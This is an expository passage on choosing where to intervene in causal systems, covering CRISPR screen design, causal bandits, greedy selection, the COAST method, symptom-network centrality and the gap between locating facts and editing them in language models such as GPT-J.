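In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 1,349 completed CRISPR screens to choose which genes to test next. It uses the hits and misses so far to estimate which untested genes are most likely to be hits. Because there are few results early on, a general language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds. On 20 newer screens, ten rounds of 100 genes covered about 5% of the candidates and found 27.7% of the hits, 5.67 times as many as random choice would. These tests replayed finished screens, so the method has not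 yet guided a new experiment.

In one example, a screen with 169 hits, the transformer working alone found 60 of them among its first 1,000 genes. The 100 genes it chose for the fourth round included 11 hits. When the researchers withheld the results of the first three rounds, its choice included 7. Feedback from those rounds therefore added 4 hits, and most of the success in the fourth round came from what the transformer had learned from older screens.

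Sometimes the researcher first needs to know which variables affect which. Suppose A and C are both correlated with B and with each other, but the correlation between A and C disappears once B is known. Three causal structures fit these observations equally well, and setting B distinguishes them.

| Structure | Does A change when B is set? | Does C change? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | No | Yes |
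| A ← B ← C | Yes | No |
| A ← B → C | Yes | Yes |

Setting A would be a worse choice, because two structures would remain if B didn't respond. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) presents a method that picks the single variable whose intervention settles the direction of the most connections. It also gives a fast way to compute the smallest set of interventions that settles the direction of every connection, if each intervention may set several variables at once.

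A researcher can move a network to a particular state without learning the whole causal graph. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) describes a method that updates a causal model after each test and uses it to choose the next intervention. The method generally needed fewer tests than existing criteria on simulated data and on gene activity in single cells.

### What a known causal graph rules out

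If the graph is known, a researcher can discard many interventions without testing them. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) shows which ones. The smallest interesting case has three variables, Z → X → Y, and the goal is to make Y equal 1 as often as possible. Z and X can each be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, which gives nine possible interventions.

Suppose first that no hidden factor affects more than one variable. Z then influences Y only through X, so setting Z just changes how often X takes each value. If Y is 1 in 70% of cases when X is 1 and in 40% when X is 0, a setting of Z that makes X equal 1 in 80% of cases gives

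0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

This is an average of 70% and 40%, so it can't exceed 70%. Setting X directly to its better value is always at least as good, and setting Z as well adds nothing. Only two of the nine interventions, X = 0 and X = 1, need to be tested.

A hidden factor that affects both X and Y changes the answer. Let U be an unmeasurable stress signal that is present half the time, and let X be a gene that responds to it. X copies U when Z is 0 and takes the opposite value when Z is 1. Y is 1 whenever X matches U.

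| Intervention | How often Y is 1 |
|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 100% |
| Z = 1 | 0% |
| X = 0 or X = 1 | 50% |
| X and Z both set | 50% |

Fixing X stops it from responding to the signal, so the site closest to the outcome is now the wrong place to intervene. In other networks with the same graph, setting X is best, so the researcher has to test setting X alone and setting Z alone. The researcher can skip the other five interventions because setting both variables gives the same result as setting X alone, and setting neither gives an average of the results for Z = 0 and Z = 1.

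For larger graphs, Lee and Bareinboim find the candidates as follows:

1. Start a territory that contains only the outcome.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the territory, and everything downstream of the members that can still affect the outcome. Repeat until nothing new joins.
3. The direct causes just outside the territory form one set worth testing.
4. Fix some of the variables inside the territory, which cuts them off from their causes, and repeat the steps to find other sets.

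In the example, the territory starts as Y and grows to include X, and its border is Z. Fixing X shrinks the territory to Y and makes X the border.

In a simulation with five variables to intervene on, this left 16 of 243 interventions to try. After 684 trials, an algorithm limited to those 16 was choosing the best one at least 95% of the time. When it could choose from all 243, it reached only 85% after 10,000 trials. The best intervention sets only two of the variables, so the algorithm never found it when Lee and Bareinboim had it set all five every time.

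The savings can be much larger. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* gives an example with 200 variables in which the graph reduces the problem to two. If the effects are also linear, each result says something about interventions that nobody has tried. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, studied the total loss from not choosing the best intervention every time, and proved that it grows at most roughly as

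d^(L + 1/2) × √(N × T)

Here N is the number of variables, T the number of tests, d the largest number of connections at any variable, and L the length of the longest causal path. Going from 20 to 40 variables raises the number of possible interventions from a million to a trillion, but raises this limit by only 41% if d and L stay the same. Longer paths raise the limit much more. With d = 3, going from L = 5 to L = 10 multiplies it by 243.

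This approach depends on a correct graph, including the hidden causes, and it helps little if the graph is dense. In GPT-2 small, every head and MLP layer writes directly to the final vector, so they are all direct causes of the output. With no hidden causes, the rule would leave only the option of controlling all of them at once.

Expensive interventions usually have side effects, so considering one outcome is rarely enough. In *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026) extended the approach to several outcomes and showed that an earlier extension had kept some sets that can never be best. They also found that comparing interventions in pairs isn't enough. Suppose treatment A scores 0 on benefit and 1 on safety, B scores 0.5 and 0, and C scores 0.25 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both measures, but giving A to half the patients and B to the other half averages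 0.25 on benefit and 0.5 on safety, which is as beneficial as C and safer. Mixing treatments this way is more useful for a policy covering many patients than for a single operation.

### When adding the best next site is good enough

If the budget allows several changes, the simplest plan is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the site that brings the most further benefit. If adding a site never hurts, and the benefit of adding it never grows as other sites are chosen, this search achieves at least 63% of the best total benefit possible with the same number of sites.

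Suppose the budget is k sites and an empty set has a value of 0. At any point, adding all k members of the best possible set would close the remaining gap to its value. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those k sites must add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is always less than 1/e, or 37%. Therefore

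greedy value ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best value ≈ 63% of the best value

For example, suppose a researcher can disable two genes and wants to disrupt as many of six pathways as possible. Gene A disrupts pathways 1 to 4, gene B disrupts 1, 2 and 5, and gene C disrupts 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection starts with A and then gains only one more pathway from B or C, for a total of five. B and C together disrupt all six. The greedy result is 83% of the best one, above the 75% guaranteed when choosing two genes.

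The guarantee does not hold for sites that work only together, as the backup heads D and E did in the earlier example. The genetic equivalent is a *synthetic lethal* pair, in which a cell survives the loss of either gene but not of both. Testing every pair would find these, but 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs.

Current models do not predict the effects of untested pairs well enough to help. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) compared eight prediction methods, including simple addition of the two single-gene effects, on pairs whose genes had only been tested separately. No neural network consistently beat addition, even though interactions were large, at 68% of the total effect in one dataset and about as large as the total effect in another. GEARS, a well-known network for this task, did worse than addition on all 75 evaluations in the first dataset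 and all 44 pairs in the second.

Gao also found that the further a GEARS prediction departed from the sum of the single effects, the larger its error tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Discarding the half of the predictions that departed most cut the average error by 38%. This relationship was much weaker when only the 20 most affected genes were counted. A strong predicted interaction is therefore a reason to test the pair before trusting the prediction.

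### COAST: from single drivers to combinations

*Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (Song, Mueller and Manatakis, May 2026) introduced COAST, which looks for the changes that would turn one state of a system into another, such as a diseased cell into a healthy one. COAST needs measurements of both states but no earlier interventions.

1. Select the genes that differ between the two states, along with others that probably regulate them.
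2. Learn a causal graph of these genes, and fit a model of how each depends on its direct causes in each state.
3. Replace these dependencies one by one with those of the target state, in many different orders, and give each gene a score for how much of the overall difference it explains.
4. Keep the highest-scoring genes, stopping when the next one would add almost nothing.
5. Search for combinations of these genes, and for the size of each change, that minimize

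(distance from the target state)² + γ × (disturbance of the target state)² + λ × (total size of the changes)

The middle term penalizes treatments that would also disturb healthy cells. A larger λ gives smaller combinations, so the researcher repeats the search with different values and favors genes that keep appearing. The search can also exclude genes that no drug can target.

In simulated networks of 100 variables, Song and colleagues changed 1, 5 or 10 variables and then tried to identify which ones they had changed. COAST's top choices contained 95% to 100% of the true targets. Choosing the variables whose averages had changed most found only 60%, 40% and 24%, respectively, because a change spreads downstream, where other variables can shift more than the one that started it. But these simulations suit COAST, since the two states differed only through interventions in a single causal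 network.

They then used data from melanoma cells in which earlier researchers had knocked out one gene, to test whether COAST could identify that gene. It ranked the correct gene first in all three cases.

| Knocked-out gene | Share of the shift explained by changing it | Share explained by COAST's best combination |
|---|---|---|
| CTSD | 74.8% | 82.0% (3 genes) |
| TGFB1 | 57.0% | 65.0% (2 genes) |
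| B2M | 27.7% | 65.7% (4 genes) |

Each of these shifts came from a single knockout, so the better fit of a four-gene set probably reflects noise, unintended effects of CRISPR or errors in the model. Song and colleagues present the combinations as an advantage, but a combination that accounts for more of a shift isn't necessarily closer to its cause.

Their last test concerned the maturing of brain cells that produce myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. The genes COAST chose were mostly known markers of mature cells, and changing them in the model affected genes involved in myelination, while changing randomly chosen genes didn't. This is weaker evidence, because they used the same fitted model to choose the genes and to predict the effects of changing them. The activity of a gene that helps build myelin may also result from maturing rather than cause it. Nobody has yet tested COAST's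 proposals in a new laboratory experiment, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals are only as good as the causal graph.

### Are central nodes good targets?

When researchers know little else about a network, they often start with its most central nodes, such as those with the most or strongest connections. But a node can be central because many others affect it. For example, if pain, worry and poor sleep all cause fatigue, fatigue has strong links to all three, but relieving it with a stimulant does not change its causes.

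In genetics, *MechPert* (2026) criticizes the practice of choosing genes by their number of connections in protein networks, because these counts don't capture how regulation varies between contexts. Gao's results also suggest caution, because GEARS made its largest errors around genes whose activity is correlated with that of many others. Removing this correlation network from the model cut its average error by about a third. COAST can use a different centrality measure, how often a gene lies on the shortest path between others, but only to help shortlist regulators before the causal analysis.

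The evidence on mental health symptoms is similar. Haslbeck and Fried (2016), in *How predictable are symptoms in psychopathological networks?*, reanalyzed 25 datasets and calculated each symptom's *predictability*, the share of its variation that the other symptoms explain. They give the example of two patients with insomnia. In one, worry and poor concentration explain 80% of the insomnia, so treating the worry might well improve sleep. In the other, they explain 11%, so it makes more sense to treat the insomnia directly or look for causes outside the network.

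Centrality can't distinguish these cases reliably. The total strength of a symptom's connections had an average correlation of 0.74 with predictability, but in some datasets symptoms with the same centrality had predictabilities anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Centrality based on shortest paths had practically no correlation with predictability (0.01). Predictability, however, doesn't show which of two connected symptoms causes the other.

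Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SymPerturb converts symptom-network structure into testable intervention priorities*, compared centrality with simulated treatment. They set each of 22 symptoms in an artificial network to zero or weakened it, and ranked the symptoms by a combination of measures such as the improvement in the others. This ranking correlated only 0.52 with the ranking by centrality. The figure is provisional, because they have since changed the formula and say the scores need recalculating. The simulation also treats correlations as if they were effects, so it doesn't show which symptoms would be good targets in patients. Even under these ideal conditions, data from 250 simulated patients typically identified only three of the true top five symptoms.

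Centrality is therefore a reasonable way to decide which nodes to examine first, but too weak a basis for an expensive or permanent intervention.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

Researchers can test sites in a language model much more thoroughly, but a lasting change differs from the patch that located the site because it alters weights that the model uses on every prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave the first strong evidence that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where patching finds it.

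The experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could state correctly, such as the country where a university is located.

1. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighboring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They repeated this across the model.
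2. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that makes a small, targeted change to the weights of one MLP layer. The new answer was false, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried the edit at nine different layers.
3. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved, and checked whether edits worked better at layers where patching had found the fact.

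The patching results didn't predict the editing scores. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet the patching results added at most 3.2 percentage points. They helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a goal that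 closely resembles the patching test but has little practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Spain" and layer 20 adds 1. An edit at layer 6 that adds 7 to the logit of "Sweden" would change the answer, even though both later layers still contribute to "Spain". Patching finds where the information is, which may not be where an editor needs to make a change to get the desired effect.

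The study covered only short English prompts about simple facts and no model larger than GPT-J, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. It still gives convincing support for finding the best layer for an edit by trying the edit itself at several layers.

### When localization does help

Patching was more useful for other choices, such as which token to target. Hase and colleagues point out that patching had shown the last token of the subject's name to be important, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token instead of another.

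Localization is also a much better guide when the lasting change is the same as the test. Setting a head's output weights to zero, for instance, has exactly the same effect as zero-ablating it on every prompt. Removing the five math heads that Bair and colleagues found with compressed sensing damaged math far more than general tasks, but the same approach failed for hazardous biology. Localized removal can therefore work for a skill that depends on a few heads, but not for knowledge that is widely spread or stored elsewhere.

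The location of a fact could matter more for lasting *unlearning*, the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model, than for the edits Hase and colleagues studied. They measured whether the model still gave the original answer after an edit, but not whether anyone could recover it. In the example above, an edit at layer 6 could also lower the logit of "Spain" enough to stop the model giving that answer, but layers 15 and 20 would still contain the information. This hardly matters when correcting an outdated fact, but if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, a differently worded question or some further training might bring it back.

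Many researchers still locate where to intervene before making a change. An April 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues arranges more than 200 papers in the order "Locate, Steer, and Improve". That order makes sense for choosing candidates, as long as researchers then test the change itself.

### What a saved copy can undo

An edit to a model's weights lasts, but the researcher can undo it if they saved the original weights. The table compares such edits with other changes.

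| Change | Is there a way back? | What the researcher can rehearse on |
|---|---|---|
| Patch during one run | The next run is normal | No rehearsal needed |
| Weight edit in a private model | Load the saved weights | An exact copy |
| Gene knockout in a cell line | Not for the altered cells, but others remain | Another batch of the same cells |
| Release of a model's weights | None, because other people keep copies | An exact copy, before the release |
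| Removal of tissue from a patient | None | No exact copy exists |

Loading a saved copy of the old weights reverses an edit to a model, but it doesn't undo any effects the edited model has already had, for example if it gave thousands of people bad advice.

Patients are the hardest case because doctors can only approximate a permanent change before making it. For example, surgeons can briefly disrupt a small area of the brain with an electric current while the patient is awake, and spare the area if the patient stops being able to speak. This resembles a temporary ablation. But the brain has months to adapt to a permanent loss, so the long-term effect can be better or worse than the temporary one.

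### From shortlist to commitment

The name-picking circuit shows why these steps belong together. A researcher who wanted GPT-2 small to lose the ability to pick names would probably start with the three name movers, which have the clearest role. Deleting them permanently would achieve little, because the backups would take over. Testing the deletion on a copy first would reveal this in minutes.

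1. Screen the candidates with whatever is cheap: gradients in a neural network, or a causal graph and earlier experiments in a biological one. Keep a longer list than seems necessary, and include known backups and pairs that may work only together.
2. Verify the shortlist with reversible interventions, such as patches, temporary drugs or partial doses. Test the sites together as well as separately, since the final change will affect them all at once.
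3. Rehearse the actual change on a copy. To edit facts in a model with 28 layers, a researcher could try 50 facts at each layer, starting from the saved weights every time. That takes 1,400 edits. The best layer should then prove itself on 50 other facts, because the winner of so many trials owes part of its score to chance.
4. Measure side effects on the same copy. After an edit about Paris, paraphrases of the question should give the new answer, while questions about Marseille should give the old one. Other abilities need a check too. For unlearning, it is also worth trying to recover the knowledge through rewording and further training.
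5. Decide beforehand what result would be good enough, and commit only if the rehearsal reaches it. If the change allows stages, begin with the part that is easiest to reverse. A company can offer an edited model through its own servers for a few months, where it can still replace the weights, before it lets anyone download them.
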